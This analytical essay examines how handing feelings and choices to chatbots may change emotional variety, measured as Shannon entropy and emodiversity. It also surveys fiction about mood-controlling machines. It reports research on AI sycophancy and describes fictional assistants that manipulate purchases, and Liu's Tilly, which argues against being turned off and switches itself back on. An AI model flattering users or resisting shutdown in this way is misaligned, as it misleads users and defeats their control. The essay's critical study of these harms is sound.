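# Affective entropy and handing emotional and behavioural choices to AI systems

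## What it means to hand over feelings and choices, and how emotional variety is measured

Delegation to an AI system means letting software advise on, draft, choose or carry out something that a person would otherwise decide or do. People have long delegated in this way to friends, doctors and secretaries. Chatbots, which answer in ordinary language, and recommender systems, which pick the next song or video, have extended the practice to feelings: how angry to be, what to say to a partner, what to put on after a bad day. Companies run most of these systems, and a company can earn more when people use its system longer or rate it more highly, whether or not those people end up better off. "Affective entropy" is a loose name for something that might change along the way, namely the spread of emotions that a person or a population feels. ("Affective" is the psychologists' adjective for emotion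 and mood.)

For example, a woman whose friend has cancelled dinner for the third time in a month tells a chatbot what happened and asks whether she should be angry. The chatbot replies that anger would be understandable and offers to write a message. She reads the draft, changes a word and sends it.

Asking for advice left her the most to do. She still had to weigh the chatbot's opinion against things she had not typed in, such as the friend's sick father or the two dinners she herself had cancelled last spring. Asking the chatbot to draft the message handed over more than the typing, because many people find out what they think by struggling to phrase it, and the friend will read the message as hers. She could still have refused the draft.

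Letting the system choose removes or postpones that refusal. Suppose she had told an assistant program to answer her messages and maintain her friendships. She might learn the next morning that it had forgiven the friend on her behalf. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) cites a 2024 article in which K. Hill tried something similar, a "decision holiday" with AI in charge.

Letting the system regulate her mood is different because it need not involve any decision. An app might guess that she is upset and queue gentle music, or she might open the chatbot every evening simply because it settles her. This changes the state in which she will later judge the friend, the draft and the advice. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) call the extreme form of this "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses come over time to reflect the system's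 shaping and no longer her own history of valuing things. They model the idea on what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which form when people come to like what they have had to settle for. It would be hard to test because, as they point out, the reshaped feelings may seem authentic to the person who has them.

In practice, these degrees of delegation overlap. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, soften their judgements when the user seems distressed. If the woman seems upset when she asks "should I be angry?", the answer is partly advice and partly comfort, and she can't easily tell how much of it is comfort. The result also affects the friend, who never consulted a chatbot.

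### Engagement, sycophancy and persuasion

Such a system might affect her in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is engagement optimisation, which means tuning a system to increase measured use, such as clicks, time spent, replies or return visits, all of which are behaviour. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish research on how systems capture attention and lengthen sessions from their own work on what happens to a person's emotional life. The same mechanisms may harm emotional life, but session length does not measure that harm.

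Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three types, which can be illustrated with a user complaining about a friend who cancelled plans. Informational sycophancy concerns facts ("yes, she always cancels"), cognitive sycophancy concerns evaluations ("yes, that was selfish of her"), and affective sycophancy concerns feelings ("yes, you have every right to be furious"). The paper attributes sycophancy to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement, rather than to an intention like a human flatterer's. It also distinguishes sycophancy from error, because a sycophantic answer may happen to be true. The friend may really have been selfish, so a single reply is poor evidence of sycophancy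 either way. A better test would be to tell the same story from the friend's side and see whether the chatbot agrees with her too.

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or favours, caused by a message or conversation. Researchers usually report a persuasion effect, which is the average change in a stated attitude compared with a control group that did not get the message. The control group matters here because anger at a friend tends to fade overnight on its own.

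A system can hold a user's attention, flatter them or persuade them without doing the other two. A video queue can keep someone watching until two in the morning without flattering them. A chatbot can praise a user's decision to send an angry message without changing their mind, because they had already decided. Sycophancy can even look like the user persuading the model. Du and colleagues describe models that begin with a counter-argument and drop it once the user pushes back. These behaviours may reinforce one another, since approval could bring a user back and give the system more chances to persuade them. But that causal claim needs its own evidence, and minutes of use are not enough to establish it.

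### Affective entropy as a number

"Affective entropy" has no established definition, and no novel, film or theory appears to have coined it. The phrase does have a natural measurable reading, which borrows a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. List some emotion categories, find the share p of a person's time (or reports, or words) that falls in each, and compute

H = −Σ p log₂ p

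where the sum runs over the categories and the answer comes out in bits. Briggs, in *Entropy*, gives the usual gloss on the logarithm: −log₂ p scores how surprising an outcome is. An emotion that fills half of someone's time scores 1 bit whenever it turns up, and one that fills an eighth scores 3. H is the average of those scores, weighted by how often each emotion occurs.

If a person divides her time equally among joy, calm, anger and sadness, each share is 0.25 and each surprise is 2 bits, so H is 2 bits, the maximum for four categories. If joy instead takes up 70% of her time and the others 10% each, joy contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or about 0.36 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.33 bits, for a total of about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.6, so her emotions are about as varied as if she divided her time equally among 2.6 of them.

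The formula has two limits. It has no term for which emotion is which, so a person who spends 70% of her time in dread gets the same 1.36 bits as the joyful one. The score also depends on how finely the list divides emotions. Splitting each of the four equal emotions into two equally common ones raises H from 2 bits to 3, although nothing in the person's life has changed.

The entropy of a population can also differ from that of the individuals in it. If one man is always calm and another is always angry, each has an entropy of zero, but their pooled reports are half calm and half angry, which is 1 bit. In general, when each person contributes equally, the pooled entropy is the average entropy within persons plus a term for how much the persons differ from one another. Here the whole bit comes from that second term. If an AI system then left both men calm half the time and angry half the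 time, each man's entropy would rise from 0 to 1 bit and the pooled entropy would stay at 1 bit, but the difference between the men would disappear. The pooled figure would not show this homogenisation, and the individual figures would suggest a gain in variety. *The Basic B*** Effect* reports a similar fall in the differences between people for choices made with AI agents.

Shannon entropy, H, falls towards zero as someone's emotions narrow towards a single state. The term "affective entropy" can suggest the opposite, because in everyday speech entropy means decay, which implies feelings running down or going flat. The everyday metaphor comes from physics, where a gas left alone spreads evenly through its container. The gas then looks uniform and lifeless, but its entropy is at its highest because it is as spread out as possible. Briggs notes that the physical and informational notions share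 a mathematical form and warns against reading more into either than a one-number summary of probabilities can convey.

Some researchers apply the phrase, or the formula, to emotional data, but they count quite different things. In *PRISM*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) define "Affective Entropy" exactly as above and apply it to simulated social media users. They gave each simulated user one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types and found lower entropy for the "thinking" types, whose probability is concentrated on a neutral state, than for the "feeling" types. This tells us little about actual people, because a language model, GPT-4o, assigned the personality and sentiment labels to the comments behind those distributions. The difference may reflect how GPT-4o characterises thinking types as much as anyone's feelings.

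*Entropy-Based Analysis of Emotional Dynamics in Doctor–Patient Co-Decision in Primary Care* (Sarango, Aguarón and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 30 real consultations, half about high blood pressure and half about abnormal blood fats. The researchers matched words to eight emotions with a standard dictionary, calculated H for every turn of speech, and divided by 3 bits, the maximum for eight categories. Entropy was higher in the blood-pressure consultations and had almost no relation to how positive or negative the language was, so it captured something that an ordinary sentiment score misses. The researchers warn that it does not directly measure psychological uncertainty or any other inner state. Short texts also limit the score, because a turn containing only two emotional labels cannot exceed 1 bit. The patterns held when the researchers excluded turns of fewer than three, five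 and seven words. Anyone who compares a person's own messages with longer ones drafted by a chatbot will need a similar check.

*Politics of Feelings* (2026) applies the same calculation to members of the US Congress and calls the result emotional diversity, meaning the diversity of the emotions they express. In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026), the shares are a computer model's predictions about each moment of a recording, and high entropy is treated as ambiguity. Entropy rises around the moments when one dominant emotion replaces another. A flat distribution therefore gives the same entropy whether the person has mixed feelings or the model cannot identify what the person feels.

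### Emodiversity and its critics

Psychologists have used this kind of measure the longest. *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) introduced emodiversity, which adapts the index ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. It captures both richness, the number of different emotions a person reports, and evenness, how equally they occur. A respondent rates how often she feels each emotion on a list, from 0 (never) to 4 (most of the time). Researchers divide each rating by the sum of all her ratings to get that emotion's share. They then multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the products and reverse the sign to get her score. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 changes only the unit, so four equally frequent emotions score 1.39 rather than 2.

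Quoidbach and colleagues explain the idea with three people. One has three moments of joy in a day, another has two of joy and one of contentment, and a third has two of joy and one of anxiety. If happiness is measured as good moments minus bad ones, the first two are equally happy and the third is less happy. On emodiversity, the first scores zero and the other two tie, because anxiety adds as much variety as contentment. The researchers also compute separate scores for positive and negative emotions, which avoids that tie. Intensity doesn't affect the score either, so someone who rates every emotion 1 gets the same score as someone who rates every emotion 4.

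Their first study recruited 35,844 people, mostly French and 79% of them women, through the website of a television series about happiness. Respondents rated nine positive and nine negative emotions and filled in a depression questionnaire. People with greater emodiversity tended to be less depressed, whether the researchers measured the diversity of positive emotions, negative emotions or all eighteen. The link held after adjusting for average levels of emotion, age, gender and personality, but emodiversity accounted for only about 1% of the variance in depression, far less than average levels of positive and negative emotion did.

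For the second study, a Belgian public health insurer wrote to 10,000 members. About 13% replied, and the study had eleven years of records on doctor's visits, hospital days and medication for the final sample of 1,273. Emodiversity across all emotions had an average correlation of −0.11 with these signs of poor health, the same as exercise did. The records make this stronger evidence than a second questionnaire would have been, but such correlations reveal little about causes. For example, people who ate healthily went to the doctor more often, though their diet presumably didn't cause the extra visits.

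The same doubt applies to emodiversity itself. *Emodiversity*, an October 2014 column in Discover magazine, objected that depression may narrow the range of emotions people feel, and criticised Quoidbach and colleagues' abstract for nonetheless referring to "benefits". They concede that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

Brown and Coyne (2017), in *Emodiversity*, asked whether the measure was a robust predictor or a statistical artifact. They disputed both the use of Shannon's formula and the original team's data analysis. The original researchers defended their results as robust and replicable. The dispute is hard to settle partly because emodiversity and average emotion are calculated from the same ratings. A person who answers "never" to most negative emotions will have a low negative average and, usually, low negative diversity too. How strongly each appears to predict depression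 therefore depends heavily on how the regression divides the overlap between them.

A later study by Urban-Wojcik, Mumford and colleagues, *Emodiversity, Health, and Well-Being in the Midlife in the United States*, used daily reports from 2,788 American adults over eight days, which rely less on memory than a single questionnaire about feelings in general. More varied positive emotion went with fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety and fewer physical complaints. More varied negative emotion went with more of all of these, the opposite of the 2014 result, but also with better executive functioning (the mental skills used in planning and self-control). The later study put both scores into the same statistical model, while the earlier one tested them separately. This difference may explain some of the reversal.

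In their data, 54% of the variation in negative emodiversity came from day-to-day changes within the same person, so a single day's reading is a poor guide to what someone is usually like. But when the researchers calculated positive emodiversity over the whole week, nearly everyone scored close to the top and differences between people disappeared. A study of how a chatbot affects emotional variety could therefore find or miss an effect depending on the period over which it measures variety.

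An overall emodiversity score can also hide opposite differences in positive and negative emotion. Anderson, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Alterations in Emotional Diversity Correspond With Increased Severity*, compared 47 young people at high risk of psychosis with 58 healthy ones. Total emodiversity did not differ between the groups, but the high-risk group had clearly less variety in positive emotion and perhaps slightly more in negative emotion. Within that group, less positive variety and more negative variety were each associated with worse symptoms.

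A high value is not a sign of health either. In *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes*, Stella, Swanson and colleagues (2022) compared 139 suicide notes with lists of recently felt emotions from people with no symptoms of depression, anxiety or stress. Their entropy measure differs from the H defined above because it describes movement from one emotion to the next. By their measure, the notes shifted more often between contrasting feelings than the lists did. Suicide notes and word lists produced for an experiment are very different kinds of text, which weakens the comparison, but the result still casts some doubt on the view that emotional variety is good in itself.

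It is unclear whether an emodiversity score reflects feeling more than vocabulary. Berrios (2019), in *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?*, places emodiversity among many measures that share no agreed definition. Another is emotional granularity, the ability to draw fine distinctions between feelings. Berrios sets the two at opposite ends of a continuum, while Quoidbach and colleagues suspect that a person needs granularity to have high emodiversity. If they are right, a chatbot that tells a user she sounds resentful, and maybe a little embarrassed, could raise her score just by supplying the words.

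Whether entropy rises or falls also depends on a person's starting mix of emotions. Suppose a chatbot is good at talking people out of anger. One woman divides her time evenly among four emotions, including anger. If the chatbot eliminates her anger and she divides her time evenly among the other three, her entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.58. Another woman is angry 70% of the time and spends 10% on each of the other three emotions. If the chatbot reduces her anger to 40% and each of the others rises to 20%, her entropy rises from 1.36 bits to 1.92. We would need to know what each woman was angry about to tell whether the second change is better, as it sounds.

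## Stories in which machines choose how people feel and act

Fiction writers explored many of these arrangements long before software could carry them out. Their stories can serve as thought experiments, because the author decides what a machine does, who controls it and what it is meant to achieve, then follows the people who live with it. The stories discussed here date from 1953 to 2025, and their authors disagree about what people lose by living with such machines, or whether they lose anything.

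### Moods

In the opening chapter of Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), Rick Deckard and his wife, Iran, each have a Penfield mood organ, a bedroom console that stimulates the brain to produce the mood they dial. The chapter focuses mainly on what feelings are about, which Shannon's formula does not measure. Setting 481 brings hope about the future, and 888 brings a desire to watch television, whatever is on. The couple also schedule their moods, and that day's schedule has Rick in a businesslike mood for work.

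He learns that Iran's schedule for the day includes six hours of self-accusing depression. One afternoon she had turned off the television's sound and heard how empty their apartment building was. Because she had just dialled 382, she noticed the emptiness without feeling it. At first she was grateful for the machine, but then she thought it unhealthy to sense an absence of life everywhere and not react. She experimented until she found a setting for despair, which she now schedules twice a month.

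Only the user controls the mood organ in this scene, and it supplies whatever the user dials without optimising anything. Iran's problem is that her feelings no longer respond to what she perceives. Suppose she spends all her other waking hours in one cheerful state. Twelve hours of despair in a month of about 480 waking hours would raise the entropy of her moods from zero to about 0.17 bits. Twelve hours of giggling would raise it by the same amount but wouldn't help her, because she wants to feel bad about something that is bad. *The Penfield Mood Organ in Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2015), an essay on the science-fiction site Tor.com, interprets her objection as a belief that emotions need to be earned. That fits her unease about effortless cheerfulness, but she also dials her despair, which takes her no more effort than dialling hope would.

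The couple's quarrel also shows how easily control can pass to someone else. Iran doesn't feel like dialling anything. Rick suggests setting 3, which makes a person want to dial, and she answers that wanting to dial is the last thing she wants. She gives in and lets him dial for both of them. He chooses 594 for her, which produces pleased acknowledgement of her husband's superior wisdom in all matters.

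In Poul Anderson's *Sentiment, Inc.* (1953), someone other than the person affected controls the machine from the start. Judy, a young actress, has turned down Matthew Snyder, a dull millionaire of nearly sixty. Snyder recommends her to a psychiatrist, Kennedy, who offers her a hundred dollars a session for three afternoons of brain measurements. In the first two sessions, Kennedy shows her words and pictures and records the electrical pattern that goes with each of her emotions. In the third, he hypnotises her lightly and repeats the names he is interested in while the machine feeds the patterns he has chosen back into her brain. She comes out in love with Snyder, even though she can still see that he hasn't half the qualities of Colin Fraser, the engineer who had been courting her.

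Kennedy defends himself rather well, telling Fraser that the women are sane, happy and in love in the ordinary way, and that upbringing, propaganda and courtship also attach feelings to people. Fraser replies that changing a mind by machine violates liberty as grossly as a concentration camp does. The plot strengthens Fraser's case, because Kennedy also makes everyone he treats revere him. When a friend hints to Judy that Kennedy may have tampered with her, she slaps him, and none of the other subjects will testify. One natural test of an influence is reflective endorsement, or whether a person still approves of it after learning how it came about and thinking it over. This test doesn't work on Kennedy's subjects, because his machine produces the approval as well as the love.

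Kennedy keeps rich clients loyal by supplying them with women. He wants the loyalty of these clients, and of politicians, union leaders and Soviet agents, so that he can end war and poverty. He has no interest in keeping people at the machine. Fraser defeats him partly by getting him to condition a wealthy stockholder to be devoted to Fraser. Kennedy points out that this makes Fraser no better than he is, and Fraser more or less agrees.

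In Cordwainer Smith's *Under Old Earth* (1966), a government called the Instrumentality rules humanity around the year 15,000, and it drugs and alters sad people until they are happy again. Curry (2022), in *Dreary useless centuries of happiness*, reads the story as a criticism of AI that detects and adjusts emotion. The Instrumentality's lords mean well, but one of them, Sto Odin, notices that populations are shrinking and that people have stopped caring for their children. A colleague answers that the lords know people are happy, because they look into brains by telepathy and monitor emotions with robots and scanners. But a woman named Santuna later explains that she looked happy whenever she thought a monitor might be scanning her.

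Curry finds that the Instrumentality makes two mistakes. It wrongly believes that its instruments give it access to other people's happiness, and its pursuit of pleasant feelings has crowded out a fuller happiness that includes purpose, attachment and some grief. Better scanners would address only the first mistake. They would detect Santuna's faked smiles, and she could no longer hide her misery. In the story, she helps carry out Sto Odin's cure, which is to bring back disease, risk and misery. Judging by the Instrumentality's own readings, the population's affective entropy must have been close to zero before then.

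The dating app in Chen Qiufan's *Affective Fallacy* (2019) tells people what mood they and others are in, rather than setting their mood. Joyce lives in a village where women label faces for the app, giving each an emotion and an intensity, such as Sadness 5 or Anger 7. The app shows such labels beside users' faces during video calls. Joyce is excited about meeting her boyfriend, Simon, without the usual flattering filters. He sees Hesitation 4 and then Fear 6 beside her face, reasons that machines don't lie, and blocks her. She later learns that Simon is an avatar designed to sell her virtual goods, and that hackers have been using such avatars to disturb people's emotions.

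Joyce has handed over the authority to say what a face means, including her own. In the final scene she tries to label her reflection, can't, and wonders whether only machines can do it. She has good reason to distrust the labels, because earlier that day, hurrying to finish work before her date, she marked a boy as Happiness 4 when he was in tears and about to shave his head and enter a monastery.

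### Words to loved ones

In Adora Svitak's *all the better to see you with*, Lia's boyfriend, Rel, lives far away and has told her that a friend, Kathryn, can see him in a way that perhaps nobody else has. So Lia gives an app called Optimal Path her chat history, her calendar and permission to send messages, and for two weeks it answers every text from Rel during the day. Shortly before midnight each day, she reads a digest of the conversation, switches the app off and types good night herself, because that is the one message she can't bear to delegate.

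Optimal Path is in many ways a better correspondent than Lia. It has searchable records of everyone Rel has mentioned by text, and its messages are sympathetic and show no annoyance when he disappears for 48 minutes. But when the couple talk on a video call, Lia can't remember who one of his co-workers is. The happier the app makes her sound, the worse she feels, and she misses telling Rel things that are of no use to him, like how someone cut in front of her in a coffee line. Rel assumes she is busy and cheerful. When he finds out about the app, he compares it to being cheated on, except that there is no other man to be angry with. He mostly wants to know how she has really been.

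Kathryn, a philosopher, argues against such apps. She grants that they may leave people feeling better heard, but those people haven't agreed to talk to software, and they can't question it the way you can ask a boyfriend why he said something hurtful. If Lia had told Rel at the start, she would have answered the objection about consent, but he still wouldn't have known how she was.

A venture-funded start-up owns Optimal Path, but its commercial interests play little part in the plot. The app ends the arrangement on its own by sending Rel a notice and a code for reading the transcripts. Its engineers stay up late looking for the fault.

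Robert Cunningham's *Scribe AI*, a prize entry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also titled *Tokens From Tomorrow*, depicts a society in which people commonly let AI write their personal messages. Margaret leaves Dustin after she gets a long text from him about her aunt while he is sitting next to her on the couch. He had set up an automatic responder for subjects that bored him. She then signs up with ScribeAI, which trains a language model on each client's old messages to write in the client's voice, and lets her "Scribe" chat to men on dating apps. Her choice is less inconsistent than it looks, because Dustin's texts implied attention that he wasn't giving her, while most of the men on the apps are also using bots.

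The Scribes soon influence decisions as well as conversations. Vincent, Margaret's next boyfriend, estimates that his Scribe held about 500 conversations before he found her. His fraternity simulates group chats with its recruits and drops a talkative, academic recruit because the simulated members worry too much about assignments. ScribeAI hires an engineer partly because his Scribe refused a pretend offer from a competitor at 50% more pay. People are accepted or rejected because of things they never wrote. The fraternity also becomes more homogeneous without changing anyone, because it picks recruits who sound like its existing members.

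Cunningham shows benefits as well as harms. Laura, a founder of the company, reports that severe loneliness has fallen to a record low and that happiness is up around the world. Margaret and Vincent learn from a dating simulator that at least 77% of their simulated conversations end in a break-up, usually after she feels neglected and he gets annoyed at her lack of ambition. They treat the result as advice, talk it over, and decide for themselves to stay together and watch for the pattern.

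### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander's (2012) short parable *The Whispering Earring*, posted as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, is a pure case of handing over decisions. When someone puts on the topaz earring, it whispers that they would be better off taking it off. If they ignore this, it never repeats the suggestion. From then on it advises them on their decisions, always in the form "Better for you if you..."

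Alexander rules out the obvious objections to the earring. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. It recommends only what will make the wearer happiest, even if that means doing a poor job at work and spending the rest of the day in bed. A book records the histories of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice.

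The earring begins by advising only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it starts advising on bedtimes and breakfasts, and the breakfast it suggests turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Eventually it switches to its native language, a stream of hisses and clicks that correspond to individual muscle movements. These sound alien at first, but with practice the wearer follows them as automatically as a person jumps at a sudden shout, and no longer has time to refuse the advice before acting on it.

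Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large and happy families. A man named Kadmi Rachumion investigates and confirms that the earring's first suggestion is always to remove it. He also questions the priests, who admit that the wearers' corpses have deformed brains. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain used for deliberate thought, has wasted away, and the parts associated with reflexes have grown abnormally large. Kadmi puts the earring on, talks with it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the treasure vaults. Alexander never reveals what the earring told Kadmi.

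Advice can be right every time and still leave someone worse off. Each whisper only has to beat what the wearer would have done unaided at that moment, which becomes easier as the brain wastes away. Suppose a woman's own choices would earn her 60 points of whatever matters to her, and the earring's choices 70. Years later the earring still earns her 70, but without it she would manage only 20, so she has far more reason to obey it than she did at the beginning. The relevant comparison is with a life in which she never wore the earring and kept practising making her own choices. One of Alexander's readers suggested that a wearer's judgement might have grown in that life. If hers had reached 80, she would have done better to follow the earring's first piece of advice, which was to take it off.

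The usual measures of a good life would miss the damage, because it is found only after the wearer dies. In the parable's records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Yet everyone who kept it on had disobeyed its first suggestion, which was to take it off, and the parable doesn't show any of them regretting that. Readers disagree about whether the wearer is gone. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* (2026) argues that a faithful enough model of a person is that person. A reply on the forum LessWrong argues that achieving someone's goals better than they do is not the same as being them.

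### Assistants for everyday life

Another of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and leaving it off for a month if it ever gave advice for no apparent reason. In A. Dot Ram's *Moira's Day Off* (2021), by contrast, Neoma has an AI assistant, Moira, in her ear every day except one a year, when it goes offline for maintenance. Most people sleep through their maintenance days, but Neoma goes to work.

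Her morning goes smoothly because Moira has already built her a routine around her hormone levels, sleep and five-year goals. Then a colleague, Andy, tells her she looks nice, and she has no suggested reply. Turning down a lunch invitation from two other colleagues leaves her as winded as her morning run did. In the sandwich shop, her smart lens shows ten dishes without the golden halo that normally marks the right one, and her heart races. She orders grilled cheese and a cookie.

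No seller appears in the story, and Moira works towards health and promotion, which Neoma seems to want. But relying on Moira has left Neoma out of practice at ordinary life. When Andy asks whether Moira is honest, Neoma realises that she has never considered it, and she isn't sure that an appropriate answer would be the same as an honest one. Andy has left his own assistant, Truman, switched on, but he uses it for advice, whereas Neoma had been using Moira for instructions. Truman gave him a 35% chance that she would come to lunch, and he asked her anyway. When she later invites him to the beach, Truman advises strongly against it, and Andy tells her that he doesn't always listen.

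Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) follows nearly the same path as the earring story but presents it as progress. Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes about a lonely programmer who at first refuses to turn on the assistant in his augmented-reality glasses. He gives in and later learns to read its messages as flashes of colour and shape, much as the earring's wearers learn to understand its clicks.

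Next he trains what he calls his meta-self. Whenever he solves a problem, the system asks him what summary would have been most useful to an earlier version of himself, and from his answers it learns to predict what he would think after longer reflection. It starts with choices about where to eat and what to buy. Later it tells him what he'll wish he had spent the day working on, goes to meetings for him and warns him when he is being rude. It also prompts him to ask out a woman named Elena, whom he marries. He adds brain scanners, then an implant that lets him remember what copies of parts of his mind have been doing. Finally he and Elena give up their bodies, merge into one mind and join a larger group mind.

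The horror of Alexander's parable is that the earring's wearers lose the neocortex, whereas Ngo's hero loses his whole brain and barely feels it. The stories differ because Ngo stipulates that the system learns from the man's own judgements and then from his brain activity, and that safeguards make him double- and triple-check every edit to his memory. He can also influence the system. When its voice sounds too harsh, he records only gentle messages for a few days, after which the voice softens and he finds it easier to be gentle with himself.

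Ngo does give him doubts. He worries that his copies may fear being shut down, and part of the merged mind sees the group mind as a surrender to conformity. It overcomes this second worry by deciding that it only wanted to be exceptional so that it could belong somewhere. That may be true, but the mind that reaches this conclusion is a product of the process it approves of, so its approval has some of the same weakness as Judy's.

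### The user's machine and the company's

In Ken Liu's *The Perfect Match* (2012), an AI assistant called Tilly wakes Sai at the best point in his sleep, finds his girlfriends and talks him through the break-ups. Tilly belongs to Centillion, a company that makes money from advertising. One morning Sai says he really wants coffee, and Tilly sends him to a new smoothie shop for which it has a coupon, though he may well enjoy the smoothie. Sai defends the system by saying that advertising exists to match desire with satisfaction, and a recommendation can be both good for him and paid for.

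That evening Sai has dinner with Ellen, who shares his tastes so completely that he is slightly bored. During a lull, Tilly suggests contemporary Japanese desserts through his earpiece. Sai notices a craving for something sweet and can't tell whether Tilly detected it or caused it. If Tilly caused it, that would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system meant to serve those wants. He switches Tilly off. Ellen is shocked and goes home.

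On the drive back, Tilly recommends kickboxing, again with a coupon. When Sai says he would rather save his money, it replies that it has calculated the optimum amount for him to consume each day. It warns him that shutting it out will make its recommendations less accurate. He turns off his phone, but Tilly wakes him with music as usual the next morning. Centillion has added an override that lets it regain access to users' lives, on the theory that most users would want one.

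In Liu's story, the harm also reaches people who never asked Tilly for anything. Sai's neighbour Jenny drives him to a run-down part of town and explains that some users preferred to live among people of their own race. Centillion ranked property listings accordingly and collected the commissions, and segregation snowballed. She adds that Centillion filters the news to keep people in a buying mood. But Jenny herself moved in next door to get Sai to plant a virus, which she supplied, in Centillion's computers.

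The company catches them, and its founder, Christian Rinn, argues that neutral information doesn't exist because someone has to decide which search results come first. He asks Sai for Sai's mother's phone number, which Sai can't give without Tilly, and then offers them both jobs. Liu makes Rinn's case a serious one. When an interviewer for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* asked Liu whether people should embrace algorithms that decide for them or worry about them, he began by saying that it depended on one's perspective.

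The earring and Tilly differ most clearly in how they respond when the user might stop using them. The earring recommends stopping before it recommends anything else, while Tilly argues and then comes back on by itself. Engagement optimisation makes sense only for a machine like Tilly, whose owner gains from continued use. The mood organ, the earring, Moira and the meta-self have no such owner in the stories as told.

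A story in which a company owns the machine isn't necessarily about engagement. ScribeAI's founder boasts that her clients spend less time on email, and Optimal Path shuts itself down. Chen's Simon comes closer, since he courts Joyce for a month to sell her things. The contrast doesn't apply at all to Kennedy, who wants political power, or to the Instrumentality, whose lords want a contented population.

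The faithful machine and the company's machine also do different kinds of harm. If Centillion gave up advertising, its smoothie recommendations would become more trustworthy, but Sai still wouldn't know his mother's phone number. If an advertiser bought the earring, its advice would get worse, but the wearers' brains would waste away as before. So evidence that companies tune their products to hold attention does not support Alexander's worry that people lose abilities they stop using, and evidence of that loss does not show that anyone profits from it.

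### What stories can establish

A story can show that a harm is coherent. Alexander describes someone who takes good advice and ends up prosperous, loved and free of regrets, yet something terrible seems to have happened to them. Anyone who claims that good advice cannot have harmed such a person has to explain what is wrong with the example. Smith's story similarly challenges the claim that a government which eliminates sadness has made people happy.

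Stories can also suggest what a harm might feel like. A researcher studying messages written by AI would probably think to ask recipients whether they felt deceived, but might not think to ask whether they felt cheated on with no rival to blame, or whether the sender had started to miss them. Svitak's story suggests both of these questions, but it isn't evidence of how people would answer.

Stories like these can't show how likely or common the harms are, because the author sets the facts. The earring is always right because Alexander wrote it that way, and nothing in the parable explains why following good advice should destroy a brain. A reader posting as ari_rahikkala objected that the wasted brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a harder case. In it, glasses make salad taste amazing and swindlers look like swindlers, with a knob that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.1 they might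 only protect the wearer from a few favourite temptations. The wearer would still make every choice, so it would be much harder to say what the glasses had taken away. Another reader remarked that a bad argument is easier to get away with in a mysterious parable than in a clear essay.

Ngo's story is a useful check on the others because it follows similar steps to the earring story but ends happily, and both are internally consistent. Reading more stories wouldn't settle which is closer to the truth, since writers need eventful plots and are unlikely to write about an assistant that gives mildly useful advice for forty years. The stories' smaller details are no more reliable. A reader told Ram that Neoma regains her independence too abruptly, and Ram agreed, explaining that the story was submitted on a Friday evening while a child cried outside the bedroom door. Neoma's recovery therefore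 shouldn't be used to estimate how quickly people recover from relying on an assistant.

In February 2026 another reader told Ram that *Moira's Day Off* had gone from thought-provoking science fiction to realistic commentary, though this is one person's impression. Chen's story is even easier to mistake for evidence, because the World Economic Forum commissioned it for its Global Risks Platform and presents it alongside scenarios from its 2019 *Global Risks Report*, which are meant to provoke thought about real dangers. Chen invented both the hackers' attack on people's emotions and the rise in the global suicide rate that follows it.

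## Whether something is lost when the machine chooses well

Suppose the woman whose friend kept cancelling dinner has a better chatbot than any on sale. Its advice is good, she is happier for taking it, and nobody earns anything from her use of it. Complaints about advertising, flattery or bad advice don't apply to her. If something is still wrong, then delegating a choice involves a loss even when it is done well.

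### Whether the earring's wearer survives

In the purest version of this case, Scott Alexander's story of the whispering earring, the wearers prosper while their brains waste away. On the usual reading, the wearer is now only a contented puppet who has lost her agency, the capacity to act on her own decisions.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* argues against that reading on grounds of personal identity. The wearer goes on living a coherent life after her neocortex has gone, so her memories, tastes and attachments must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only candidate. It must therefore contain a very accurate model of her. The essay holds that this model is her in most or all of the ways that matter, just as a simulated abacus that gives the right answer to every sum is a real abacus. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, for whom psychological continuity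 is what matters in survival, and on this view the wearer's mind has moved from her brain to the earring.

The author also denies that the earring takes over too much. People already leave most of their behaviour to processes they don't supervise, such as choosing which muscles to contract to pronounce a word. The author takes ADHD stimulants, which make it easier to pursue existing goals, and approves of their effects even when not taking them. The earring's first piece of advice, to take it off, might be a fair warning to people who would regard the process as death.

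The LessWrong reply is that serving a person's goals better than she could is not the same as being her. The difference is clearest when the earring is compared with the jewel in Greg Egan's stories, which one of Scott Alexander's readers mentioned in 2012. The jewel sits in a person's head and learns to predict the brain's responses, and surgeons can remove the brain once the predictions are indistinguishable from perfect. The jewel therefore does what the person would have done, whereas the earring does something better and so different. The earring has to know the wearer well to do this, but a wife can know her husband well enough to finish all his anecdotes without his mind existing in hers.

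This reply weakens the essay's argument without proving that the wearer is gone. People on stimulants also choose differently and remain themselves. The answer depends on whether the earring reasons like an improved version of her or like a stranger trying to make her happy, and the parable leaves this open. If she would be happier being less sarcastic, the earring would have her stop being sarcastic, and the records would show only that her life was successful.

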